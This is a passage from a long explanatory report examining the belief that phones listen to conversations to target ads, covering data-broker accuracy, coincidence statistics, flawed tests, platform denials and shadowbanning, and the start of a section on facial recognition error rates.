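Household data have similar problems. A study commissioned by CIMM (2025), an American media measurement group, examined nearly a billion records and found that companies matched an internet address to the correct postal address only 13% of the time. Television companies that want advertisers to use other methods helped to commission the study, but it used internet providers' own records as the benchmark, which makes the result more credible. A company can see that two phones share an internet address without knowing what street they are on, so the study does not show that the Wi-Fi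 explanation for Ben's ad fails 87% of the time.

Errors also compound when a company combines several sources. Truthset's *Challenges of Using IP Address for Audience Identification and Measurement* (2025) gives an example. If 51% of the links between email and postal addresses are right, and 43% of the labels for traits like age and income are right, only about 21% of ads reach the intended audience. This estimate is a little low because an ad sent to the wrong person can still reach someone of the right age.

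These tests mostly concern brokers. Meta probably has more accurate data about its own users, because they log in and many of them state their age and gender, but it is unclear how much more accurate. *Into the Unknown* (2026), a study of who gets to see which ads, reports that advertising platforms do not publish estimates of how accurate their data are and that outside audits disagree.

Mistakes can even produce the ads that people find most suspicious. Neumann and colleagues found that brokers were worse at identifying gender in households with children, probably in part because people there shared devices. Similarly, a company that confused Ben's tablet with Anna's phone might show him an ad meant for her, and to Ben it would look as if someone had been listening.

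## Why does a matching ad feel like proof?

People remember an ad that matches something they said more easily than the thousands that match nothing. Someone who talks about many things and sees many ads should expect a few striking matches a year even if no phone is listening, but hardly anyone knows how many to expect. Psychologists have described several habits of attention and memory that make matches seem like stronger evidence than they are. Most of the evidence for these habits comes from experiments that did not involve advertising.

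### Effects borrowed from other research

Research on conversation-related ads has mostly measured which explanations people believe. Segijn and colleagues asked people how likely it was that "the offline conversation made the ad stand out more to me". The answers show how many people accept priming as an explanation, but not whether a conversation changed what anyone noticed. To test that, researchers could assign people different topics to talk about, show them all the same feed, and compare which ads they remembered.

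People can also accept priming and still suspect their phones. Segijn and colleagues found that in the Netherlands and Poland, people who had noticed a matching ad considered both priming and eavesdropping more likely than other people did. The researchers had expected them to consider priming less likely.

Journalists often explain matching ads with the frequency illusion, the impression that something is everywhere once a person starts to notice it. Marketplace's *Is your phone listening to your conversations* (2019) suggests that someone may always have had ads for cookies or socks in their feed but scrolled past them until a chat with a friend. This is plausible, but Marketplace reports no test of it.

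The linguist Arnold Zwicky coined the term "frequency illusion" in a 2005 Language Log post about grammar, *Just between Dr. Language and I*. A group at Stanford was studying the use of "all" to report speech, as in "she's all 'no'". Students on the project said their friends talked like this "all the time", but when they recorded long conversations with those friends, they hardly ever heard it. Zwicky thought the illusion was probably only part of the reason for the mismatch, and he gave examples of other expressions that were as common as people believed.

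Researchers have done little systematic testing since. *Are We Indeed So Illuded?* (2022) compares claims in Dutch usage guides with what newspapers and magazines printed at the time. One claim from 1964 concerned *zwempoel*, a non-standard word for a swimming pool. It appeared 69 times in the newspapers, against 91,854 times for the usual word. People who write usage guides are not typical readers, because they are always looking for mistakes, but someone who suspects their phone of listening is also looking for matching ads.

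Illusory correlation is the tendency to see a link between things that occur together no more often than chance would produce. Loren Chapman demonstrated it in *Illusory Correlation in Observational Report* (1967) by showing people pairs of words. Each word on the left appeared equally often with each word on the right, but people remembered "bacon" appearing with "eggs" more often than it had. A conversation about tents and an ad for a tent are also related in meaning, so Chapman's result makes it likely that people misjudge whether the two are linked, although his experiment did not involve ads. To test the link, a person would have to count the matches, the tent conversations that no ad followed, and the tent ads that followed no conversation.

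Events close together in time also look like cause and effect. In *Temporal Contiguity and the Judgement of Causality by Human Subjects* (1989), Shanks, Pearson and Dickinson had people press a key and watch for a shape to light up on a screen. The longer the delay, the less people thought the key had caused it. Similarly, people in the three-country survey who remembered a short gap before the ad were more likely to suspect eavesdropping. But a fast ad is better evidence of listening than a slow one only if listening would produce ads quickly, and Amazon took about a week to label accounts after Alexa shopping commands.

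Segijn and colleagues suggest that the illusory truth effect, the tendency to find a statement more believable after meeting it several times, may explain why people who notice matching ads more often are more likely to believe in eavesdropping. They cite a 1977 experiment by Lynn Hasher and colleagues, in which students rated the truth of plausible statements over several sessions and gave higher ratings to the repeated ones. This explanation is doubtful because a repeated statement contains no new information, whereas a fifth matching ad is new evidence, even if weak. The effect could more easily explain why people believe a story they keep hearing from others.

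A matching ad may also result from something the person did: they searched for the product and forgot. Some of the survey's respondents thought that *other* people must have forgotten looking a product up. Segijn and colleagues did not compare anyone's memory with their search history, so nobody knows how many matches this explains. Individual cases would be easy to check, because Google lets people look through their saved searches. Without that check, "I never searched for it" is fairly weak evidence, since a person may not remember a ten-second search made three weeks ago on another device.

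### How many matches should chance produce?

A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how often ads could match conversations without any listening. Suppose someone talks about 10 topics a day and sees 100 ads a day, and each ad has a 1 in 20,000 chance of matching each topic. That makes 1,000 possible pairs a day, so the person should expect 0.05 matches a day, or about 18 a year. If they notice a quarter of these, they will notice four or five a year.

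If the ads arrive evenly over 16 waking hours, the same assumptions also give the number of matches within a shorter or longer period after the conversation.

| Time between conversation and ad | Expected matches per person per year |
|---|---|
| Up to a week | 128 |
| Up to a day | 18 |
| Up to an hour | 1.1 |
| Up to two minutes | 0.04 |

Even the two-minute match that one survey respondent gave as a reason for suspicion would happen to about one person in 26 each year. Anyone who counts ads from the whole following week could find far more matches.

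The result depends heavily on the assumed 1 in 20,000 chance, which nobody has measured. If the real chance is ten times lower, a person would notice a match only about once every two years. But people talk about things that interest them, and advertisers try to target people with those interests, so matches should be more common than they would be under random pairing. Ads also repeat, so eighteen matches might come from only six campaigns, which a person would probably experience as six events.

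Online stories need a different calculation, because people mostly read the most remarkable ones. In a large enough population, even very unlikely things will happen to somebody. Diaconis and Mosteller (1989) called this the law of truly large numbers in *Methods for studying coincidences*. In a country of 250 million, roughly the population of the United States at the time, something that happens to one person in a million each day happens to 250 people a day. That is about 91,000 cases a year, or "close to 100000" in MathWorld's *Law of Truly Large Numbers*. Some of the 250 will post about it that evening, but the people it didn't happen to have nothing to post.

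The law explains why there will always be astonishing stories about listening phones, but it doesn't explain why one person keeps getting matches. The first calculation is more useful for that. Neither calculation shows that a particular ad matched by luck. Diaconis and Mosteller also wrote, in a passage that the blogger Richard Carrier quotes, that vast numbers of coincidences have hidden causes that nobody ever discovers. A matching ad quite likely has a hidden cause, such as a purchase that a shop reported to Meta.

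### What is one match worth as evidence?

A match that could easily happen by chance is still some evidence of listening, because a listening phone would presumably produce more of them. Bayes' rule gives the amount by which it should change someone's mind:

odds after the ad = odds before the ad × (probability of a match if the phone is listening ÷ probability of a match if it is not)

Odds compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false, so a probability of 1 in 1,000 is the same as odds of 1 to 999.

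Suppose, again with invented numbers, that someone talks about going on holiday and then watches for a holiday ad. If the phone is listening, the probability of seeing one is 0.9. If it is not, the probability is still 0.2, because many companies advertise holidays and the person may have looked some up. Seeing an ad therefore multiplies the odds that the phone is listening by 0.9 ÷ 0.2, which is 4.5. Someone who started with a 0.1% probability of listening should now raise it to about 0.45%, which is still very low.

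If no holiday ad appears, the odds should fall. The probability of seeing no such ad is 0.1 with listening and 0.8 without it, so each non-match multiplies the odds by 0.125. One non-match therefore more than cancels out one match. But people rarely count non-matches, because nothing draws their attention to them. The table shows how much this matters for someone who starts at 1 in 1,000 and someone who starts at 1 in 5.

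| What the person counts | Starting at 1 in 1,000 | Starting at 1 in 5 |
|---|---|---|
| One match | 0.45% | 53% |
| Three matches | 8.4% | 96% |
| Five matches | 65% | 99.8% |
| Five matches and four non-matches | 0.045% | 10% |

Five matches are enough to convince even the sceptic if they forget the non-matches. If they count four non-matches as well, both people should believe in listening less than they did at the start. The table also treats each match as separate evidence, which favours the belief. If all five ads came from the same forgotten search, they should count as little more than one match.

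A believer could reply that phones might listen only sometimes. This claim is harder to refute, but matches also support it less. If listening raised the probability of a match only from 0.2 to 0.3, a match would multiply the odds that phones listen by 1.5, and a non-match would multiply them by 0.875. Five matches would raise the odds less than eightfold, compared with more than 1,800-fold in the original example.

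An ad for something obscure is much better evidence than an ad for a holiday. In the earlier calculation, a given topic had a 0.5% chance of matching an ad within a day. Using that figure in place of 0.2, a match multiplies the odds by 180 and raises the sceptic's estimate from 1 in 1,000 to about 15%. So when people say the product was too unusual for a coincidence, their reasoning is partly sound. But the 0.5% applies to a topic picked in advance, not to whichever of the year's 3,650 topics happened to match, since some match was almost certain. People also usually have a reason for talking about an obscure product, such as an article they read online, which could also have led to the ad.

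### Can a reasonable person end up believing?

Someone who starts by giving listening a 1 in 5 chance needs only one match to think it is more likely than not, and their arithmetic is correct. This person and the sceptic disagree about how plausible listening was before the ad appeared.

In *From mere coincidences to meaningful discoveries*, Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2007) define a coincidence as an event that supports an alternative to what someone currently believes, but not necessarily by enough to make up for how unlikely the alternative was. People in their experiments judged the strength of coincidences accurately, so Griffiths and Tenenbaum concluded that irrational beliefs often come from overestimating how plausible a new cause is, not from misreading the evidence.

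Griffiths and Tenenbaum point out that taking coincidences seriously can lead to discoveries as well as mistakes. In 1854 the physician John Snow saw that cholera deaths in London clustered around a water pump, and correctly suspected the water. During the Second World War, many Londoners believed German flying bombs were landing in clusters, but a later count of 537 bombs in the south of the city matched what random scatter would produce. Griffiths and Tenenbaum did not study ads, where people may be worse at judging the evidence because they never see most of it.

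A starting estimate of 1 in 5 that phones eavesdrop to target ads could be reasonable for someone who has read that contractors heard Siri recordings and that Cox Media Group sold "Active Listening", but not that the FTC found no voice data behind it. Someone who also knows that no audit or insider has exposed such a system should start much lower, but not at zero, because a hidden transcript would be hard to find.

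People who learn more about ordinary tracking should also treat a match as weaker evidence of listening, because a company that knew about a purchase could show the same ad as one that heard the conversation. Someone who thinks companies know only what people type into a search box may put the probability of a match without listening at 0.2. If they learn how many shops report purchases to Meta, they might raise it to 0.6, and a match would then multiply the odds of listening by only 1.5.

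### A home test that could work

People who want to test their own phones need a way to separate listening from everything else that produces matches. Scientists have standard methods for this. The computer scientist Peter Norvig, in *Warning Signs in Experimental Design and Interpretation*, treats it as a warning sign when researchers could have used a randomised control group and didn't, and explains why it helps if neither the participants nor the experimenters know who is in which group. Two people with two spare phones could apply both ideas at home:

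1. They write ten topics on paper, choosing products that companies advertise but that neither of them has looked up. They never type the topics into any device.
2. They set up the phones identically, with new accounts, the same apps and permissions, and separate mobile connections.
3. They write down how long each round will last and what result would count as a success.
4. One person, the speaker, secretly picks a topic with a ten-sided die and talks about it near one phone several times a day. The other phone stays where it cannot hear.
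5. The second person, the logger, does not know the topic or which phone heard it. The logger scrolls through the same apps on both phones for the same length of time, records every ad, and guesses a topic for each phone.
6. They do ten rounds before comparing the guesses with the topics.

The logger should guess right by luck about once in ten rounds for each phone. It would guess right four or more times for the phone that heard the speaker by luck only about 1.3% of the time, so four would be a reasonable target to write down in advance.

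Choosing the topics at random corrects for some products having far more ads than others. If both phones are full of ads for baby products, a logger who guesses "babies" every time will still be right only about one time in ten. The silent phone helps catch mistakes. If the logger can also guess the topics from that phone's ads, the information must be getting out in some other way, perhaps because the speaker looked something up.

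Writing the target down first matters because people can find a match in almost anything afterwards. A psychology blog from Macmillan Learning makes the general point that some astonishing coincidence is certain to happen, even though any specified one is very unlikely.

Rounds of three days would be long enough to test the common claim that ads appear within hours, but could miss a system as slow as Amazon's labelling of Alexa users. Rounds of two or three weeks would cover that, but the test would take about half a year. Even a clear positive result would not prove that an app had used the microphone, and someone would still have to inspect the phone to find out how the topic got from the conversation to the ad. A negative result would be strong evidence that phones don't usually use the microphone to target ads, but only weak evidence that they don't do it once in a hundred conversations.

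### Why viral tests fail

The person who talked about hair implants and then saw ads for them had chosen the topic, knew what to look for, and used their own phone. They had no second phone kept in silence for comparison, and they could decide after seeing an ad whether it counted as a match. Stopping to photograph a hair implant ad may also bring more of them, because platforms can treat the pause as interest.

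Academic researchers have made similar mistakes. In *On the Capture and Use of Private Conversations on Mobile Phones*, Fondevila-Gascón, Puiggròs and colleagues (2023) concluded that tourism companies collect and use what people say near their phones. *Is your phone listening to you to sell personalized ads?*, an article from Esade, the business school where one of the researchers works, describes ten tests with 27 participants. Groups of up to three people talked within a metre of a phone for ten minutes about a trip to somewhere like Rome or Budapest. They then browsed as usual for five days and took screenshots of related ads. Every test produced at least one tourism ad, and half produced an ad for the destination itself.

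Sealed envelopes kept the topic secret until the conversation began, but the same people who had the conversation then looked for matching ads. Esade doesn't describe a control phone that heard no conversation, and every topic was a kind of travel, which companies advertise heavily. If each participant saw 100 ads a day, the group would have seen 13,500 in five days. The apps and websites Esade lists served 93 matching ads, or about 0.7% of that total. It would not be surprising if 0.7% of the ads people see were about travel anyway. The ads for specific destinations, which appeared in five of the ten tests, are more interesting, but without a comparison nobody can say whether that is a lot for places as popular as Rome.

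In an informal test by the marketing blog 60 Second Marketer, participants talked near smart speakers about guns, retirement, foreign languages and babies. Most reported no related ads, and almost three quarters of the ads the others reported were about babies. Someone who tested only one topic might have reached opposite conclusions about whether the speakers were listening, depending on whether they chose babies or guns.

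Wandera's test did include phones in a silent room, but it also tried only one kind of product, pet food.

One of Willison's main reasons for not believing that phones listen for ads is that no experiment has shown that they do. This is a good argument, since a proper test needs little more than two cheap phones and patience. It would be stronger if more people had run one, because most of the tests online could not have settled the question either way.

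## Why do denials and explanations fail to convince?

Companies have denied for a decade that they use phone microphones to choose ads, and the evidence suggests they are telling the truth. But a company that did listen would deny it too, so a denial alone gives people little reason to change their minds. Explanations of ad targeting are more useful, but they rarely account for the particular ad that made someone suspicious.

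### The denials and their reception

In 2016, after articles suggested that Facebook was listening to conversations, Facebook said it did not use the microphone "to inform ads or to change what you see in News Feed". It said the app used the microphone only with permission, and only for features that needed sound, such as video recording. Trusted Reviews, a technology website, reported this answer and then told readers who still had doubts that they could turn off the app's microphone permission.

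On two consecutive days in April 2018, members of Congress asked Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, whether the company listened to people through their phones. Senator Gary Peters said that constituents and some of his staff suspected Facebook of "mining audio". Fortune (2018) reported that Zuckerberg answered no and called the idea a "conspiracy theory".

The next day Representative Larry Bucshon raised it again, with examples from his family. His son had talked with colleagues about a type of suit and saw ads for suits the following day. Bucshon and his mother-in-law had talked about her brother, who had died about ten years earlier, and that evening Facebook showed her a collage of photos in his memory.

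Zuckerberg replied that Facebook did not collect what people said in the background and had no contracts with anyone who did (U.S. Congress, 2018). He suggested that many such cases were coincidences, or that people had also visited a website about the thing they were discussing. Bucshon was glad to hear that Facebook wasn't listening, but remained "skeptical that someone isn't".

That was a fair response, since Zuckerberg could speak with authority only about Facebook. But the collage was a weak example, because it wasn't an ad and Facebook presumably already had the photos. If the family was talking about the brother near an anniversary, the date could explain both the conversation and the collage.

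Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, has twice denied that the app listens to users' conversations and predicted that people would not believe him. In an interview before the 2020 American election, described in CBS News' *Instagram's head insists the app isn't listening in on your conversations*, he said, "I recognize you're not gonna really believe me." He repeated the denial and made a similar prediction in a video he posted in October 2025. One person replied that this was "exactly what I would say if I was listening to people's conversations", as quoted in The Tribune's *Instagram does not hear your talks, swears CEO*.

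Replies to a video are a poor guide to how many people it convinced, because those who believed Mosseri had little reason to comment. But the earlier denials did not end the suspicion, since most people in the three-country survey still thought it likely five years after Zuckerberg's testimony.

### How much is a denial worth?

The sceptical reply to Mosseri is right that a denial is weak evidence, since a company would probably deny listening whether or not it did. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company that listens would deny it 95% of the time and one that doesn't would deny it 99% of the time. Someone who thought there was a 20% chance that the company was listening should lower that to about 19% after hearing the denial.

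A denial to Congress should count for more, because knowingly lying to Congress is a crime and a company with something to hide could give a vague answer instead. If a guilty company's chief executive would risk a flat denial only half the time, the same person's estimate of the chance of guilt should fall from 20% to about 11%.

Zuckerberg did give a vague answer to another question at the House hearing, when Representative Kurt Schrader asked whether Facebook could follow people around the web after they had logged out. He said that people had control over the information Facebook collected for ads, and that it might keep track of some logged-out use for security. The contrast makes his microphone denial a little more believable, but it also meant that viewers heard him clearly deny something Facebook apparently did not do while being vague about tracking that was real.

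Facebook's record gave people other reasons for doubt. According to the committee's briefing for the hearing, Facebook's Beacon system tracked what people did on other websites in 2007, even if they had logged out and had declined to share the activity with friends. In 2011 the FTC charged Facebook with telling people they could keep information private and then repeatedly allowing others to see it. Facebook settled by agreeing not to misrepresent how it protected people's privacy.

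The hearing was about Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm that had obtained data on about 87 million Facebook users. Zuckerberg explained that in 2015 Facebook had asked for the data to be deleted and had been told that it was, but had recently heard that it wasn't. Facebook had accepted that assurance without checking it, and the public was now in much the same position with Facebook's own assurances.

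The wording of the denials also matters, because each one rules out eavesdropping in the strict sense but leaves open other uses of speech or personal data.

| Denial | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2016 | Using the microphone to choose ads or News Feed stories | Using recordings for other purposes |
| Zuckerberg in the House, 2018 | Background listening by Facebook or its contractors | What happens to recordings people make on purpose |
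| Mosseri, 2025 | Eavesdropping through the phone's microphone | What people tell Meta's AI assistant |

The gap in the 2018 denial mattered a year later, when Facebook was reported to have sent users' audio to an outside company for transcription. Senator Peters asked Zuckerberg to explain his testimony (Reuters, *Democratic U.S. senator asks Facebook CEO if he gave 'incomplete' testimony*, 2019). In 2018, Peters had asked whether Facebook used audio to "enrich personal information about its users". Transcribing recordings is different from using them to build profiles, so Zuckerberg's "no" could still be true. But someone who had taken it to mean that nobody at Facebook handled people's recordings would understandably feel misled.

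Mosseri posted the video on the same day that Meta announced it would soon use conversations with its AI assistant to choose ads and recommendations. Roytburg (2025) reported in Fortune that this included the voice assistant in Meta's new smart glasses. Anyone who saw both pieces of news that day could understandably have confused them.

In the video, Mosseri pointed out that constant listening would drain the phone's battery and turn on its microphone indicator, which Meta doesn't control. This was the best part of the video because it didn't depend on trusting him.

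### Why explanations fall short

In 2025, Mosseri also gave four reasons an ad might match a conversation: the person had looked at the product online, their friends or similar people were interested in it, they had scrolled past the ad earlier without noticing, or it was chance.

In the earlier CBS interview, Mosseri said there were "two ways that can happen": luck, and having recently looked at similar content on the platform. He did not mention the data that shops send Meta about their visitors. The interviewer, Gayle King, had said she had not searched for the product, so she needed to hear about the data Meta gets from other companies.

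Even with the fuller list, people can't tell which explanation applies to the ad they saw. They can't easily disprove that they scrolled past the ad last week or that a friend's interests influenced it. To someone already suspicious, an explanation that could fit any ad may seem no better supported than the microphone theory.

Facebook offers a notice called "Why am I seeing this ad?" for individual ads. In *Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media* (2018), Andreou, Venkatadri and colleagues tested these notices by running their own ads, so they knew which characteristics had been targeted. They found that the notices were often incomplete and sometimes misleading. If an advertiser combined several characteristics, such as an interest and a type of job, the notice showed at most one of them, and tended to show the most common. An advertiser could therefore hide a rare and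 sensitive characteristic by adding one that many people share. Facebook has since changed the notices, so these details may no longer apply.

An accurate notice can also leave the user's question unanswered. If Ben asks why he got the tent ad and learns that the shop wanted people interested in camping, he still doesn't know how Meta decided that he was interested. He could even take the notice as confirmation that Meta had heard him talking to Anna.

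People who look for better information often don't find it. A 2020 European Union consultation asked people whether they could find out why a platform had recommended a product, video or article to them. *Mysterious and Manipulative Black Boxes* counted 583 answers in which people said there was not enough information and 58 in which they said there was at least some. Some of those who had looked found the explanations too vague or too hard to understand. People who answer a consultation on regulating platforms are probably more critical than most, so the ratio is a poor guide to what the general public thinks.

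The study also cites surveys in which transparency improved people's trust in recommendations and their view of a system's privacy, but argues that a company can violate someone's privacy whether or not they are worried about it. Similarly, an explanation of an ad can calm people without telling them anything true, and a complete account of what shops report to Meta might alarm them more than the idea that their phone's microphone was listening.

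Some explanations fail because of their tone. A popular Twitter thread explained ad targeting through shared internet addresses and phones being near each other. In response, *Is your phone listening to you* (Creative Good, 2021) objected to treating anyone who suspects a device of listening as a poor dupe of a conspiracy theory. That complaint seems fair, especially as the explanation based on shared internet addresses is itself uncertain.

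### The case of shadowbanning

People have good reason to distrust platform denials, because users were partly right in an earlier dispute about shadowbanning. The word originally meant hiding all of a person's posts from everyone else without telling that person. Many people now use it for any hidden reduction in how many others see a post. According to *Shadowbanning Is Big Tech’s Big Problem*, Mosseri said in 2020, "Shadowbanning is not a thing."

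Whether platforms' denials of shadowbanning were true depends on how the term is defined. EastMojo (2022) explains that platforms tended to deny shadowbanning in the original sense, while most admitted to reducing the visibility of some content. Gillespie (2022), in *Do Not Recommend*, notes that YouTube and Facebook had openly acknowledged policies for reducing "borderline" content. A user who complained that Instagram was hiding a post could therefore receive a denial that was technically correct but didn't answer the complaint.

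Cotter (2023), in *Shadowbanning is not a thing*, calls this kind of response "black box gaslighting", based on interviews with 17 Instagram influencers and online discussions of the dispute. People assume that a platform knows its own algorithm best, so it can make users doubt what they have worked out for themselves, and outside criticism becomes easier to dismiss. "Gaslighting" suggests that the platform means to confuse people. Interviews with influencers can't establish that, but the response can have this effect whether or not the platform intends it. Nicholas (2022), in *Shadowbanning*, describes a similar cycle of vague denials, accusations of gaslighting and more conciliatory blog posts.

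Instagram later became more open. In *Shedding More Light on How Instagram Works* (2021), Mosseri wrote, "It's hard to trust what you don't understand." He also conceded, in a passage Dazed quoted, that Instagram had not always done enough to explain which content it would recommend. In December 2022, Instagram began telling professional accounts when it was keeping their posts out of recommendations, according to Engadget's *Instagram is telling creators when and why their posts are ‘shadowbanned’*.

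Outside tests have supported some of the complaints. Hundreds of users accused Instagram of hiding posts in support of Palestine after the Israel–Hamas war began, according to The Markup's *How We Investigated Shadowbanning on Instagram* (2024). The investigation found that Instagram had demoted nongraphic photos of soldiers, tanks and destroyed buildings in Gaza. Twitter had blamed apparent shadowbans on a bug. In *Setting the Record Straighter on Shadow Banning*, Le Merrer, Morgan and Trédan (2020) tested whether the affected accounts were scattered at random, as they would expect from such a bug, and found this unlikely.

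People were right that platforms hide posts, but they were not good at recognising when it had happened to them. Suchow, Burton and Ashrafimoghari (2023), in *The Design and Operation of Digital Platform under Sociotechnical Folk Theories*, studied Reddit, which does shadowban users. One of its forums has a bot that tells people whether they are shadowbanned. Users checked there 94,173 times over about a decade, and only 3.4% of the checks came from shadowbanned users.

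Some of the other 96.6% had a basis. Reddit can also remove a single post without telling the user, and the study counted suspicions prompted by such removals as false if the account was not shadowbanned. Some people may also have used the forum out of curiosity. Even so, most users who checked were wrong about their accounts. When the researchers asked 500 of them why they had been suspicious, the most common reason, mentioned by 16%, was getting less engagement than expected.

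Low engagement is hard to interpret even with far more data than a user has. For *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok*, Ibrahim and Girmay (2026) recorded the views of 2,753 videos from 67 political accounts every hour for most of April 2026. When they treated each hourly count as separate evidence, TikTok seemed to be suppressing one side, with overwhelming statistical significance. But hourly counts of the same video are not independent, just as repeated sightings of one ad campaign are not separate coincidences. When they compared whole accounts instead, the difference disappeared. The study found no sign of a large effect, though it could have missed a small one or the demotion of individual posts.

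The shadowbanning dispute is therefore a good reason to check how a company defines what it denies, but it is much weaker evidence that phones eavesdrop. Platforms acknowledged reducing the visibility of posts, and outsiders found cases of it, but nobody has produced a comparable case of a platform recording conversations for ads. Zuckerberg's denial also covered contractors and any background listening, which left far less room to hide behind a narrow definition.

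### Does it matter if people are wrong about the microphone?

Many people who accept that phones don't eavesdrop for ads see little harm in others thinking they do. In their view, the theory is wrong about the microphone but right that companies collect a great deal of data and have far more power than their users, and it may even help people remember this.

Willison rejects this argument and calls the belief "damaging" for three reasons. It makes some people stop trusting their phones. They may ignore real threats because they have already decided to put up with an imaginary one. And if they think companies secretly record everyone and nobody stops it, they may conclude that nothing can be fixed. Willison also argues that people need an accurate picture of tracking to campaign against its worst abuses.

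The first harm is plausible, although some distrust is deserved because voice assistants do record by accident. The second has less support, since the three-country survey suggests that most people who suspect that microphones are listening are also aware of other tracking. They could still underestimate it, because someone can know that companies use searches without knowing that shops report purchases.

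The truth can also make people fatalistic. Someone who learns how much data shops send directly to Meta may feel as helpless as someone who suspects Meta of listening through the microphone. The Tribune reported that people would not be able to opt out of Meta's use of their AI chats for ads.

Another defence of folk theories is that they can be practical knowledge. In *Practical knowledge of algorithms*, Cotter (2022) studied BreadTube, a loose network of left-wing YouTubers and their audiences, and interviewed 20 of its members. Cotter distinguishes knowing *that* an algorithm works in a certain way from knowing *how* to get something done on a platform. For example, some social media users avoid certain names or keywords to keep algorithms from picking up their posts, and they don't need an exact account of the software if the tactic works.

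The eavesdropping belief does badly by Cotter's standard, though Cotter was not writing about microphones. The valve theorists Kempton described misunderstood the furnace but still saved fuel when they turned down the thermostat. Someone who turns off an app's microphone access or tapes over the microphone can still get matching ads, and the tape also makes phone calls harder. They may think the precaution worked if a week happens to pass without a matching ad, or decide that the company has found a way around it when one appears.

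Turning off the microphone takes a few seconds, which may be part of its appeal. Someone with a more accurate theory has more useful options, but they take longer. Engadget's *How to limit Instagram from using your data for AI and ads* explains that stopping Instagram from collecting a person's contacts means changing a setting on every device. The person has to delete contacts they have already uploaded separately, which Meta says can take up to 90 days. Meta also combines information from linked accounts, so the person may want to separate those too. These steps don't stop all tracking, but they reduce the data Meta can use.

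On balance, Willison is right that the error matters, mainly because it leads people to spend effort on the wrong setting. The other side is right that the suspicion behind it is often reasonable, and that dismissing it is a poor way to start. Scientific American's opinion piece describes a friend who remained unconvinced after being sent evidence for six months about how companies really share data. The friend might have been more convinced by downloading his own Facebook data, as the Consumer Reports volunteers did, and looking through the list of companies that had sent information about him. Facebook has no obvious reason to exaggerate the length of that list, whereas it has an obvious reason to deny listening.

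## Do people overrate facial recognition, citizen scoring and psychological profiling?

People overrate all three. Facial recognition can now find one face among millions, but people mostly exaggerate what a match proves. China punishes some people through blacklists, but it does not give every citizen a single score. Cambridge Analytica misused people's data, but its personality profiles probably changed few votes.

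### Do people think facial recognition never fails?

Surveys give little sign that most people believe facial recognition can identify anyone, anywhere, without error, as it does in films. In January 2026, the psychologists Kay Ritchie and Katie Gray surveyed 1,001 people in England and Wales. Only around 10% felt confident that they knew a lot about how and when police use facial recognition, according to the researchers' article on the University of Reading's research blog. In the pair's 2020 research, many British focus group participants thought the technology was science fiction, so they were underrating it.

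Many people also doubt that facial recognition is accurate. Biometric Update's *Different responses worldwide to facial recognition in criminal justice, report suggests* describes research in which people were unsure how well it worked, particularly in Britain. In a survey for the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, 49% believed it might work less well for some demographic groups. *Three in five Britons fear being wrongly caught* (McDonald, 2026) reports a poll in which more than three in five Britons feared that it would wrongly implicate them.

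These questions measure worry better than they measure beliefs about error rates. Still, the clearest examples of people treating a facial recognition match as proof come from police forces rather than the public.

### How face matching works

Unlocking a phone with your face is one-to-one matching. The software turns the new image and the stored one into lists of numbers, calculates a similarity score, and accepts the face if the score is above a threshold. Whoever runs the system chooses the threshold. A higher threshold lets in fewer strangers but rejects the right person more often.

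Police trying to identify an unknown suspect use one-to-many matching, which compares one face with every face in a database. Each comparison is another chance of a false match. Apple says a random person has about a 1 in a million chance of unlocking someone else's phone with Face ID. At that error rate, a search of 12 million mugshots would produce 12 false matches on average, so a large search needs a much stricter matching threshold than a phone.

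The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests facial recognition algorithms. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Face Recognition Technology Accuracy and Performance* explains that NIST sets the threshold so that only 0.3% of searches for people who are not in the database return a false match, then counts how often the algorithm misses people who are in it. The top 16 algorithms on the current leaderboard all miss fewer than 1%, according to the University of Reading article.

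NIST's Patrick Grother demonstrated facial recognition in a June 2026 talk. He put a 2004 portrait of himself into a database with 12 million other people and searched for it with ten algorithms. They ranked the portrait first even when the search photo was ten years newer and showed his face in profile. In his slides, *Face Recognition*, Grother (2026) says that a search will succeed every time if the algorithm is recent and good, the person is in the database, the stored photo is not too old, and the image is unaltered and reasonably clear.

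The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* puts the error rate at about 1 in 1,000 for cooperative uses such as passport checks, but says accuracy is much lower, and harder to measure, for surveillance images. Poor images can cause a system to miss a match, and Grother showed that a tiny, blurred face can also get a high similarity score against a stranger's.

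### Why a low error rate can still mean many false matches

Suppose police scan 50,000 people outside a stadium, ten of whom are on a watchlist. If the system wrongly flags 0.3% of the others, it will produce about 150 false alerts. If it misses 1% of the people on the watchlist, it will correctly flag about ten. Roughly 94% of the alerts will be wrong, even though the system classifies about 99.7% of people correctly.

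The false alerts outnumber the correct ones because almost everyone in the crowd is innocent. Police can reduce false alerts by raising the threshold, but will then miss more of the people they want. The miss rates in the last two rows of this table are invented.

| False positive rate | Miss rate | False alerts | Correct alerts | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 1% | 150 | 9.9 | 6% |
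| 0.01% | 10% | 5 | 9 | 64% |
| 1 in 300,000 | 20% | 0.2 | 8 | 98% |

The last row is closer to the results that London's Metropolitan Police reports. In the year to September 2025, the force said it scanned more than 3 million faces and received about 2,000 alerts, ten of them false. Critics who apply NIST's 0.3% to a London street therefore overstate the number of false alerts, perhaps by a factor of a thousand. But the figures come from the force itself and don't show how many wanted people walked past undetected.

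### How a match becomes an arrest

Most of the known wrongful arrests began when a detective searched a database for a face from a security camera. Police often set no minimum similarity score for these searches, so the software returns a fixed number of the most similar faces, perhaps eight. If the suspect is not in the database, all eight people are innocent, so Grother gives the algorithm's false alarm rate in that case as 100%.

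A person then has to reject all eight, which is hard because the software has picked the strangers who look most like the suspect. People are generally bad at comparing unfamiliar faces. The University of Reading article cites two standard tests in which error rates reached 32.5% and 34%.

American police have often treated such a candidate as the culprit. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* reports that police arrested a man in 2023 for allegedly trying to lure a child away from a McDonald's. He said he had been more than 300 miles away, but they used a facial recognition match to dispute his alibi. He was later cleared, and he sued in June 2026. CBS counts over a dozen wrongful arrests linked to the technology in recent years.

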